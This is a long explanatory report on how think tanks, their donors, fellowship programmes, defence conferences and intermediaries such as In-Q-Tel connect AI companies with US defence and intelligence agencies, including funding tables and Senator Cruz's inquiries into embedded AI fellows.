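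In a private briefing, officials can ask about things they would rather not raise in public, and the researcher learns from their questions what they fear. In a war game, participants play governments or companies in an invented crisis, and umpires decide the results of their moves. An official who has an hour to decide whether to shut down a dangerous model learns what information is missing, and an engineer at the same table learns how slowly governments decide. The outcome is not a forecast, because it depends on the crisis the designers chose and on the umpires' rulings.

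Some think tanks sell access to such occasions. The Quincy Institute found that the Wilson Center offered donors who gave $100,000 a year "intimate and private salon discussions" with its senior programme directors. The Atlantic Council promises its corporate partners private dinners and briefings. This access matters more now that the Pentagon limits which outside events its staff may attend.

Officials who decide to act need a text, often quickly, so a think tank that has already drafted one has an advantage. Other think tanks offer to help carry out a policy after it is adopted. When President Trump signed an order in 2026 on voluntary testing of frontier models, the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* praised it and offered to help build the testing system.

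People also carry ideas when they change jobs. Jason Matheny worked at IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He led White House policy on technology and national security before becoming head of the research organisation RAND in July 2022, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Jason Matheny*. When the Biden administration ended, most of the president's senior AI staff went to universities and think tanks, and some joined AI firms, Pirate Wires reported.

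### One proposal, from commission to statute

Outsiders can rarely follow an idea through all these stages, but they can for some proposals of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in its defence act for the 2019 fiscal year. The commission was an official body, but it did a think tank's work and its staff later formed one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. The 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. Government agencies lent it civilian and military staff, as its director acknowledged in the NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*. Potential sellers and buyers of military AI therefore helped write the advice on how much of it the government needed.

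One of its complaints was that the government had too few people who understood software. The proposal to give the Pentagon an officer for recruiting them left this trail:

1. **March 2021.** The commission delivered its final report. The table of contents in the NSCAI's *The Final Report* includes a chapter on technical talent, which warned that without digital experts the government would stay unprepared to buy, build or use AI. The commission also supplied draft laws and executive orders, as it explained in the preface to the NSCAI's *Final Report*.
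2. **Spring 2021.** Schmidt testified to Congress about the recommendations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, said that its members would spend six months working with Congress, the White House and the Pentagon's AI centre. Their main aim was to get particular proposals into the next annual defence act, as reported in Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.
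3. **December 2021.** Congress passed that act. It created the post of Digital Talent Recruiting Officer in the Pentagon, which Ryan Johnson of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) identified as a commission proposal in CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021).

Johnson was disappointed that Congress had shown little interest in a larger idea, an academy to train technologists for public service. Creating a post cost little and fitted easily into a bill that Congress passes every year. But a post in law doesn't guarantee that a capable person fills it, so the evidence shows influence on the statute without establishing whether the Pentagon hired any better.

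The commission had begun lobbying for its ideas before its final report. Its former spokesperson told The Batch that lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the previous year's defence act. The same article credits the commission with a part in more than 190 laws in 2021 alone. That figure can't be a count of statutes, since Congress enacted fewer than 100 that year.

When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the team behind the commission's 756-page report would carry on with money from his family's nonprofit fund. According to SCSP's launch announcement (2021), Work joined the board, as did Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief who had also run CNAS. Bajraktari, who became chief executive, later told senators that SCSP was carrying forward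 the commission's mission. It holds its own events and still sends proposals to the government. In one memo, it advised the Trump administration to give the Pentagon a budget for AI, software and automation outside the yearly cycle, according to Defense Daily's *Eric Schmdit-Backed Foundation Advises New Tech Innovation Budget for DoD*.

The work became harder for outsiders to check when it moved from a federal commission to a private nonprofit. As a federal advisory committee, the commission streamed about 15 hours of meetings, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, and released over 2,500 pages in response to freedom-of-information requests. SCSP advises on the same subjects with much of the same leadership, but it is not bound by the transparency rules that applied to the commission.

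### RAND and its government clients

RAND does most of its work under contract to governments. It runs several federally funded research and development centres, which are private institutions that do long-term research for agencies. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year. The Pentagon's central offices and other national-security agencies supplied $82.1 million of this, the Air Force $55.7 million and the Army $47.1 million, for a total of $184.9 million, or 39%. Including the Department of Homeland Security raises the share to 52%. RAND's clients include the NSA and the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO.

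A contract researcher can see problems, and sometimes secrets, that a university professor never hears about. But the client chooses many of the questions, and a RAND team that wants another contract has a reason not to embarrass the client.

Companies gave RAND only $2.9 million directly. According to the Quincy Institute, RAND refuses money from firms, or parts of firms, whose main business is supplying the Pentagon. That rule excludes missile makers but probably not AI developers whose customers are mostly civilian. Money from technology fortunes reaches RAND mainly through philanthropy. Gifts and foundation grants came to $91.4 million, almost a fifth of RAND's revenue.

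One large donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy said he divided it among a technology-policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. The foundation later gave another $2.5 million for training and research, and then $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

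### Donor-funded and university centres

CNAS depends on a broad mix of donors. Four gave $500,000 or more each, the top band on its list for October 2024 to September 2025: Amazon, Coefficient Giving, the arms maker Northrop Grumman, and the CDAO. Amazon, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, and the CDAO, which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, were therefore among the largest supporters of a think tank that advises on military AI. Google, Meta and the drone maker Anduril each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, while Microsoft, NVIDIA and Scale AI each gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on the list. Four Pentagon bodies together gave at least $950,000.

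CNAS responds to suspicion about such money on the same page, where it says it has sole editorial control over its work, takes no institutional positions, does no lobbying and publishes its donors every year. Having many donors also helps, because CNAS could survive losing any one of them. This protects it less when donors want the same thing. Amazon, Northrop Grumman and the CDAO, for example, would all gain if Congress spent more on military AI.

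The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is similar but has a larger audience in Congress. The Quincy Institute found that, over two sessions, the House of Representatives called CSIS to testify more often than any other think tank.

CSET is part of Georgetown University, so its researchers can draw on the university's academics and do not have to sell each study to a client. Between 2019 and 2021 it received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, which supplied almost all its funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). A grant that large lets a centre hire specialists before any agency asks for them. It also means the centre's existence can depend on which problems one foundation thinks matter.

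| Recipient | Source of the money | Period | Amount | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Defence and national-security agencies | Fiscal 2025 | $184.9 million of $469.7 million | RAND |
| CNAS | Amazon, Coefficient Giving, Northrop Grumman, CDAO | Oct 2024–Sept 2025 | At least $500,000 each | CNAS |
| CNAS | Large defence contractors | 2019–2023 | $6.6 million | Quincy Institute |
| CSIS | Large defence contractors | 2019–2023 | $4.1 million | Quincy Institute |
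| CSET | Open Philanthropy | 2019–2021 | $97 million | Washington Examiner |
| 50 leading think tanks | Large defence contractors | 2019–2023 | Over $34.7 million | Quincy Institute |
| The same 50 | Foreign governments | 2019–2023 | Over $110 million | Quincy Institute |
| The same 50 | US government | 2019–2023 | At least $1.49 billion, about $1.4 billion of it to RAND | Quincy Institute |

The Quincy Institute's totals are minimums. Most think tanks report gifts in ranges, so the institute added up the low ends, and 18 of the 50 disclose no donors. It counted money from the 100 biggest defence companies and nine others, including Palantir, but left out foundations and most of private industry. The totals are therefore a reasonable guide to money from arms makers but a poor one to money from AI, since they omit all $97 million of CSET's grants. The institute is also not neutral, since it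 campaigns against what it calls an overly militarised foreign policy, and it gave its own transparency four stars out of five.

### How a fellowship works

Fellowships place experts inside the government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, picks people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, trains them in policy and helps them find placements of one or two years. Hosts include Senate offices, the Defense Department and think tanks such as RAND, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder.

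Some specialists enter federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and certain nonprofits lend employees to an agency temporarily while keeping them on the payroll. The agency may reimburse the salary or pay nothing.

Every fellow who had finished Horizon's programme stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that recommends the institute to donors. Supporters can take this as proof that the programme brings scarce talent into government permanently. Critics fear that same result, because two years of a donor's funding may help to place someone who stays for decades.

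### Senator Cruz's letters

A Politico investigation in October 2023 found that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (described in Fortune, 2023). Critics told Politico that these fellows were steering Washington's attention towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the charge in July 2024 in letters to four civilian agencies, including the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission. In the letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he pointed out that the government had met every 180-day deadline in President Biden's 2023 AI order while hiring only 150 people for AI work. He suspected that outside organisations had supplied the rest of the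 staff. Cruz cited press reports that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and Commerce, and that Schmidt had funded the placement of associates in the White House science office. He asked for names, duties and copies of the written agreements.

Cruz concluded that big AI companies were steering the administration's policy "from the inside", but his evidence did not establish that. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic was a real conflict of interest, but his foundation is not an AI company and may want things that AI companies oppose. The hiring figures also support the defence against Cruz's claim, because a government that had over 100 tasks and hired 150 new specialists was plainly short of expertise.

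Cruz had a stronger case about secrecy. Agencies do not have to report these placements to the government's personnel office. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted that in 2022 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, saw advantages in the scheme but found that nobody had complete data on its use. Cruz's letters could not supply the missing data for defence, because his committee oversees civilian agencies and he did not write to the Pentagon or the National Security Council.

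Records of one White House placement emerged in April 2026. Matheny, while working there, had brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a colleague from CSET, to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner found that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed the university each month. Taxpayers therefore covered his salary, not Moskovitz. Matheny's choice of Buchanan is more open to criticism, because Matheny had directed CSET and its main funder had invested in Anthropic in early 2021.

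Buchanan went on to help design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. But he had worked on AI and security for years, and many people with no stake in Anthropic wanted the same restrictions. He told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule, answered only to the President and senior White House staff, and used a law that Congress passed to bring in technical academics. He added that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

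In September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting Biden's order, especially the section that made developers report on their most powerful models. The letter, also released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), relied on a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. Cruz also listed ties between RAND and AI companies. Anthropic had named Matheny to the trust that oversees the company, and a RAND researcher had sat on OpenAI's board. RAND's spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

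Cruz's best evidence was that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. President Biden signed the order less than six weeks after that hearing, so the drafting must have been well advanced when the official testified. RAND may have persuaded the White House, or the official may have recommended measures he already knew the White House was drafting. A RAND paper warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

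Cruz also asked the Justice Department to examine whether a British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as a foreign agent, in a letter announced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). The centre had helped host a conference in San Francisco and lobbied American officials. The Quincy Institute, which opposes undisclosed foreign money, warns that the foreign-agent registration law is vague enough for politicians to use against nonprofits they dislike.

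### What a donor list can prove

Suppose Amazon gives money to a think tank that then urges the Pentagon to buy more cloud computing. The gift may have changed the advice, Amazon may have picked researchers who already held that view, or the Pentagon may need more computing. The list of donors looks the same in each case. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the researchers recommended before the gift and whether their advice changed when the funding ended. The Quincy Institute states that its data do not imply causation.

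Agreement between a think tank and its donor proves little about the donor's influence. Just Security compared submissions to the White House's AI consultation in early 2025. CNAS and Google, one of its donors, both wanted easier visas for AI workers. But CNAS also agreed with two companies that are not on its donor list, OpenAI on special zones for data centres and Anthropic on stopping chip smuggling. CSET, built with money from an Anthropic investor, asked the government to support open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's closed ones, and to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI firms.

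Think tanks' claims of success need the same caution. In its *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology said it was pleased that the administration's orders included many of the issues it had raised, but other groups had raised them too. A think tank has to persuade donors that it influences policy and persuade critics that donors don't influence its work, so its own account is weak evidence on both points.

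Emails are better evidence of donors' influence. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 for a private report on whether the United Arab Emirates (UAE) should join an agreement that restricts the spread of missiles and drones. Flournoy, then its chief executive, sent the UAE's ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was what he "had in mind". The ambassador later wrote that the study would help push the debate in the right direction. The donor clearly had a say in what CNAS studied, but the emails don't show that he dictated the findings. The American plan to sell armed drones to the UAE came four years later and had many other possible causes. In another case, the same ambassador commented on a draft Atlantic Council report about Iran, and its author accepted some small changes but kept her main argument.

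Donors may influence which questions researchers ask more than how they answer them. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed dozens of current and former think-tank staff and grant managers for a study of nuclear policy that the Quincy Institute summarises. One grant manager said recipients know they might lose their funding if they are "very disloyal". Donors therefore don't have to give orders, so there are no written instructions for journalists to find. The evidence concerns nuclear weapons, but AI researchers who depend on a few large donors face the same incentive. A think tank whose donors all expect AI to transform warfare may produce honest work on how to adopt it but never commission a study on whether the Pentagon is buying too much.

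Disclosure lets readers look for this kind of bias but does not remove it, and it is patchy. The House of Representatives asks witnesses to declare relevant funding, and Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute listed three arms makers when he testified about a Pentagon drone programme in 2023. But many witnesses ignore the form, and the Senate does not require one. Disclosure rules also do little against a fake research centre that lies about who runs it. Records are even less complete in the executive branch, where an official who meets an AI adviser on loan may have no central register showing who pays the adviser's salary.

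## What happens at defence conferences?

Defence conferences bring together many more officials, company staff and researchers than think-tank briefings do. They range from a public exhibition where schoolchildren can build fighting robots to a two-day symposium that admits only Americans with Top Secret clearances. Companies go mainly to find out what the agencies want to buy and to meet the people who decide.

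### Who gets in and who pays

The Aspen Security Forum in Colorado and the Reagan National Defense Forum in California are policy forums, where officials, members of Congress and executives discuss strategy on stage, usually in front of journalists. Companies can learn which rules may change. At a Reagan event in 2026, Senator Gallego argued that the military should count certain drones as munitions so that it could stockpile them, according to the Reagan Foundation's *NSIB 2026 Panel Summaries* (2026). Drone makers could expect much larger orders if the Pentagon agreed.

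Intelligence summits are more specialised, and professional associations run many of them. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, and the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA) held their summit in Bethesda, Maryland, on August 26 and 27, 2026, with panels, a career fair and an exhibition floor. Contractors chaired some panels of officials. INSA (2026) lists a vice-president of the contractor CACI as moderator of a session on faster buying, with procurement chiefs from the CIA and the NSA and a senior counsellor from Palantir as panellists.

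Trade exhibitions are bigger and more open. The AI+ Expo in Washington, which belongs to Eric Schmidt's nonprofit, SCSP, is free for visitors. Exhibitors and sponsors, including Google, fund it, according to SCSP's announcement. Stands for 2027 cost from $2,200 for a start-up to $50,500 for the largest, according to SCSP's *AI+ Expo*. Exhibitors in May 2026 included Microsoft, Google, Meta and the Department of Defense, according to George Washington University, which also had a stand. In *The Countdown is On*, Bajraktari (2026) also promised demonstrations by OpenAI and Anthropic and a separate national-security forum in the same building.

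Agencies hold industry days to tell possible suppliers what they plan to buy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, held one on AI on July 10, 2026. NGA (2026) told people to register for either the unclassified morning or the classified afternoon, so a start-up without cleared staff could attend only the morning. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own analysis agency, required a Secret clearance from everyone at its event (*DIA 2026 Industry Day Announcement*, 2026). The NSA has briefed companies at CACI's offices near NSA headquarters without requiring clearances. AFCEA Central Maryland's *NSA Innovation and Transformation Forum* invited technology firms that had never worked for the NSA, but warned them not to contact the agency directly.

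| Event | Size | Who may attend | Classified part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI+ Expo | Over 18,000 registered | Anyone | None |
| NSA industry forum | 160 places | Two people per company | None |
| NGA industry day | 400 places | Two people per American company | Afternoon |
| DIA industry day | 200 places | Two US citizens per company, with Secret clearances | Clearance needed throughout |
| AFCEA Spring Intelligence Symposium | An auditorium and overflow rooms | US citizens with Top Secret and two further clearances | All of it |

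Companies pay to attend the associations' events, while officials usually get in free. INSA's *2026 Spring Symposium* (2026) charged companies $495 or $595 per person and admitted government staff free. AFCEA charged companies up to $560 for a classified symposium and offered officials free tickets that did not include meals.

American ethics rules explain some of this care. A free ticket can count as a gift to an official, but officials may accept one to a "widely attended gathering", a large event with a varied audience, if their agency approves. AFCEA NOVA, the association's Northern Virginia chapter, advised government guests to get written permission before attending an April 2026 lunch where a product chief from the CDAO spoke.

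### From a stand to a trial contract

Talking to an official at a stand doesn't commit either side to anything. A company that wants to go further needs a private meeting, and SCSP sells exhibitors the chance to host "side events" where they can have one. At the meeting, the company tries to show its software working on a problem the official recognises.

Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's government team, described this work on a panel at Aspen in July 2025, transcribed in the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025). In her experience, officials took AI seriously once they understood it, but OpenAI had to think hard about which demonstrations would help them. It had shown them how a model could help develop drones, interpret satellite images and take over tedious tasks. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security and a former White House official, said on the same panel that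 adoption moves fastest when a senior commander starts using a model and tells everyone else to use it too. Mulligan complained that the change of president had set the companies back six months or more, after which they had to start again with "a whole new cast of characters". Companies therefore have to keep going to these events even after they know the right people.

At pitch days, companies present their products to officials who can pay for a trial. In 2019 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO, invited six companies to pitch in New York. Each had about ten minutes to present and five to answer questions. The panel included the centre's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, and two venture capitalists, who could invest in a company while the Pentagon was still deciding. Shanahan told the reporter Yasmin Tadjdeh that nobody had expected to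 sign anything that day. One of the six, Slingshot Aerospace, had already been to an Air Force pitch day in March, where the service met 51 companies, planned to invest up to $40 million and could sign a contract within minutes.

In *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, the journalist Jack Poulson gives a later example. On August 29, 2023, the Microsoft executive Jason Zander gave a keynote at an Air Force technology conference and announced a partnership with Synthetaic, a start-up whose software searches satellite images for anything that resembles a sample picture. Zander showed the software finding the Chinese balloon that an American fighter had shot down that February. It then used a sample picture made by OpenAI's image generator to find chalk maps in school playgrounds in Milwaukee. Synthetaic began a short Air Force contract the same day.

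The talk probably did not win the contract, despite the striking timing. Outside a pitch day designed for instant signing, government contracts take weeks or months to arrange, so the two sides had most likely agreed this one before Zander went on stage. The keynote could still have attracted other customers in the audience. Zander had an interest in that beyond Microsoft's, since he also advised a venture fund that had invested in Synthetaic. Microsoft confirmed the demonstration to Poulson but did not address the contract in its reply. The conference still runs, and the 2026 edition was closed to the public, according to Air University's *DAFITC 2026 to advance digital edge from enterprise to orbit*.

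Poulson's bigger discovery was slides and agendas that a Pentagon contractor had left on its website, where Google had indexed them. They came mainly from courses that taught military buyers about AI, and some of the teachers worked for companies that sell it. In October 2023 a Microsoft specialist suggested to an audience at Los Angeles Air Force Base that the military could use OpenAI's image generator to help train battle-management systems. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses at the time and dropped the ban about three months later. In March 2024 Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, asked special-operations staff whether they had an "AI ammo factory".

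The documents are almost certainly genuine. The Pentagon confirmed that they were course materials, Microsoft described its slide as an example of potential uses, and Scale AI acknowledged taking part in such courses. But a sales pitch is poor evidence that anyone bought or used the product. OpenAI denied any role in the presentation and said it had no evidence that its models had been used for surveillance, which the Microsoft slide also proposed. The courses' lists of recommended tools included Face++, a facial-recognition program from a Chinese company under American sanctions, and wrongly marked it as approved for government use.

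### What the agencies say they want

On August 27, 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told the Bethesda summit, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). INSA's programme confirms that he was on a panel there with leaders of three other intelligence agencies, but INSA's summary of the panel mentions only the growing role of commercial technology and AI.

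Kosiba said the NSA was talking to the companies that make frontier models, but he did not name them or say whether any had given it an unreleased system. "Access" could mean using a company's ordinary online service, running a copy on government computers or testing a model before release. The remark is good evidence that the NSA wanted access, though it does little to establish what the agency had obtained by then.

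Some speeches are too general to help a supplier. According to NRO (2026), the director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, told a conference in May that the country must use AI and "every emerging technology that we can". The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, was more specific at SCSP's AI+Intelligence Summit in April. Defense One (2026) reported that he wanted AI "coworkers" to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check reports against the agency's standards. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

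An agency's stated needs can also reveal its worries. Cyber Command's chief AI officer, Reid Novotny, said at another summit that month that the command could seek out companies that are "model agnostic", meaning that their products work with any developer's model. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) noted that the White House was still negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos, which only some agencies could use. Novotny said politics did not concern him at all, but a start-up in the audience still had good reason not to build its product on Claude alone.

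Industry days are the most useful events for suppliers because the agency links what it wants to specific planned purchases. NGA listed five planned purchases for its July event. One was a contract to develop and test AI models for analysing images. NGA expected to ask for bids on it by the end of September, which gave newcomers less than three months to prepare. The NSA's forum offered no contracts, but its topics included AI in every step of producing intelligence and advances in "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which means finding flaws in software and using them to break in.

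Officials also release figures at these events. At DefenseTalks, which the trade publication DefenseScoop hosted in September, a Pentagon official said the Maven targeting system had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is twice the number in Cameron Stanley's written statement to Congress. Such remarks matter more when an agency publishes less. By late November, President Trump had ordered the CDAO renamed the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), and experts were urging the Pentagon to be as open with the public about it as it had been about the CDAO (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

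The subjects officials avoid in public can be more important than the ones they discuss. One panel at the Bethesda summit urged organisations to prepare their encryption for quantum computers. INSA's summary of the session does not mention the warnings that VandeHei says AI companies were privately giving the NSA that summer.

### Why start-ups complain about approval

Companies and their allies also use conferences to criticise how the government works. The AI+Intelligence Summit drew more than 700 people to Washington on April 9, 2026, according to SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence*. Two of its speakers, Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, and Peter Ranks of the technology firm GRVTY, argued that the slow process for granting an "authority to operate" often stifles start-ups before they can deploy anything, according to SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. An authority to operate is an agency's formal decision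 that a piece of software is secure enough to run on its network. Without it, the agency can't run a company's software, even if the software works and the company has a contract.

Both men have an interest in faster approval, since Joyce now runs a consultancy and Ranks works for a supplier. Their complaint is still plausible, because a large contractor can pay its engineers through a year of security checks, while a small firm may run out of money. But an agency that approves software in a hurry may let a badly protected product, or one that a foreign intelligence service has tampered with, onto a classified network.

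Signing contracts seems to have become quicker. In 2019 Slingshot's strategy chief, Melanie Stricklan, complained that even the flexible Other Transaction agreements took about 90 days. At the 2026 summit Major General Robert Kinney, the DIA's chief AI officer, said his agency had completed its latest one in 40 days. A panel in Bethesda that included the CIA's procurement chief described cutting the agency's buying time to about six months. None of these figures includes the wait for authority to operate, so they don't address the point Joyce and Ranks made. A panel at Bethesda that included Stanley and Kinney called for automating parts of that process too.

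### The Pentagon's limits on outside events

In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen forum, citing the "evil of globalism". Mulligan and Chhabra still spoke there that week. On July 24 staff learned by email that the department was suspending participation in all think-tank and research events until further notice. Politico obtained the email, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2025) relayed its report. Newsmax's *Pentagon Halts Participation in Think Tank Events* (2025), also based on Politico's report, added that the email singled out the Halifax security forum in Canada and that officials would have to submit their remarks in advance for any event the department approved.

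In public, the department spoke of vetting rather than a ban. According to Bertuca's *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (2025), its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to lend its "name and credibility" to events that opposed the administration's values. The press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, also objected to "taxpayer-funded vacations to Aspen". Cost cannot have been the main reason, because, as Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* pointed out, the department apparently ruled out joining Aspen by video as well, and many think-tank events take place a few blocks from the White House.

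Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the restrictions permanent in a memo dated September 15. Axios quoted his argument that past appearances had tended to "canalize toward certain types of institutions". He had a point, since a few well-known think tanks, several of them funded by arms makers, had long had easy access to generals. But his rules covered every event that the US government did not organise, not just those at think tanks, and did not say which ones were forbidden, according to Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, another account based on Politico's reporting.

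Official paperwork confirms the basic rule. The National Guard Bureau's *Request for Participation in External Engagement* (2025) cites the memo and requires approval for any event with a non-federal host. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Implementation of Department of the Navy Guidance on Marine Corps Personnel Participation* requires a Marine to send a written request up the chain of command with an analysis of the event, including the type of institution hosting it. The order applies this procedure to events "subject to the enhanced framework", which implies that others are exempt.

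Critics thought the Pentagon was mostly harming itself. Price Floyd, a former head of its public affairs, told Axios that it was reducing the reach of its own message and that companies no longer knew which events to attend or support. Sabrina Singh, a spokesperson under President Biden, argued in Axios' *The Pentagon's bunker mentality* that the rest of the world takes guidance from what American officials say, and that speaking only to friendly outlets therefore leaves out most of that audience.

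On February 27, 2026, Hegseth announced that the department would stop paying for military personnel to study at several leading universities, which he accused of "woke indoctrination". According to *The Hegseth Doctrine?* (Branch and Cameron, 2026), the Army then drew up a preliminary list of more than 30 institutions at risk of losing this funding, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Supporters of the cuts also point to foreign influence. A House committee found in 2025 that six universities, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, had used public money to fund doctoral programmes for Chinese nationals, some with ties to China's military research universities.

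Branch and Cameron, who both studied at Harvard, reply that officers learn to judge new technology by working beside its developers, and that China will keep sending students to the places American officers leave. Their argument is strongest for later purchases, because an officer who has studied with AI researchers should be harder to mislead with a polished demonstration. But the policy as announced concerned tuition, and the cuts do not end the universities' defence research. Carnegie Mellon's software institute won an Air Force contract worth up to $1.5 billion in June 2025.

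### Where the contact went

Contact between the Pentagon and AI companies continued. In 2026, Pentagon officials spoke at an association lunch in April, the Bethesda summit in August and a trade publication's conference in September. Some also kept going to events run by policy organisations. Kinney and a brigadier general from the military's Indo-Pacific command spoke at SCSP's summit nine months after the suspension. Ellis didn't need Hegseth's permission because the CIA is not part of the Pentagon. Takshashila Institution's *The Pentagon’s Think Tank Ban Marks a Restructure, not a Severance* had argued that the administration was redistributing influence among think tanks rather than cutting them off, and SCSP's experience fits that view.

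It is harder to show that contact moved from think tanks to industry events. The industry events existed before the suspension, and a small-business office from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was already scheduled to attend the AI+ Expo in June 2025, according to DARPA's *ai+expo* (2025). Proving a shift would require counting officials' appearances before and after the suspension.

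Independent researchers and watchdogs probably lost more than companies did. They could question a general at a free think-tank discussion, whereas an industry symposium may cost them $500 and they cannot attend a classified one without a clearance. Some still get to speak, such as Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who was on a panel at Bethesda that discussed how often government and the AI industry work in isolation from each other. Companies can also use private dinners, which leave no programme or transcript, so outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell if companies were moving towards them.

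## Who are the go-betweens, and what do they do?

Intermediaries, or brokers, bring a company and an agency together or deliver one side's product to the other. A start-up usually needs their help to make a sale, even after impressing an official at a conference. In-Q-Tel, an investment fund set up by the CIA, finds young companies whose products the agencies could use. Palantir puts other companies' AI models inside software that already runs on secret networks. Some brokers are individuals, such as a retired general who joins a company's board.

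### Why companies don't just sell directly

A company needs its own security clearance, in addition to its staff's, before it can support secret work. Anthropic got one after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company's software must also run somewhere that meets the Pentagon's security rules. The Pentagon grades hosting services by "impact level", and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Few companies have a level 6 service, so most AI developers must rent space from one that does.

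Federal buying rules favour firms that already know them, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Sue Gordon, the CIA officer who got In-Q-Tel started, said in German's (2025) profile of the fund, *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, that Silicon Valley could not find its way in because the system was "tuned for the big guys in the defense industrial base".

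Agencies also have needs they can't state in public. If the CIA advertised for a better way to track a certain kind of ship, the ships' owners would learn what it could not yet do. A broker with cleared staff can hear the real problem and describe a harmless version of it to engineers. The secrecy continues after the sale. Peter Hadrovic, whose company makes a radio that fits over a back tooth, told German, "I'm not selling it to anybody who I can say I'm selling it to." He can't use his best customers to attract new ones, so an introduction from a trusted broker helps him more than it would help an ordinary salesman.

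### In-Q-Tel

The CIA founded In-Q-Tel in 1999 as a nonprofit investment fund that contracts only with the federal government. The fund receives about $100 million of public money a year, holds roughly $1 billion in assets and has nearly 200 employees. It has helped launch more than 800 companies.

In-Q-Tel starts with a need inside an agency. In the original design, a small CIA office called the In-Q-Tel Interface Center collected these needs and rewrote them in general terms that people without clearances could read. In-Q-Tel's staff then look for companies that might meet them. Steve Bowsher, now the chief executive, joined in 2006 and trained a group of associates to search magazines and blogs for promising firms and cold-call them, because he worried that the best ones would never apply. The fund looks into about 1,000 companies a year.

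In-Q-Tel writes up what it learns and shares it with the agencies, even when it doesn't invest. A CIA science chief told Bowsher that he valued the fund because it had usually briefed him on a new technology months before anyone else mentioned it. So a founder who takes a call from In-Q-Tel but gets no money may still have told the CIA a good deal about the product.

In-Q-Tel puts companies through a long technical examination before deciding whether to invest. One chief executive told an Air Force researcher in 2004 that a group of PhDs had sat in his office for two or three months, asking questions no commercial customer had asked. In-Q-Tel wants companies that can also sell to civilians, but it will accept a market too small for ordinary venture capitalists. Yan Zheng, its chief of staff, said the fund was content with a poor return if the government got a useful product.

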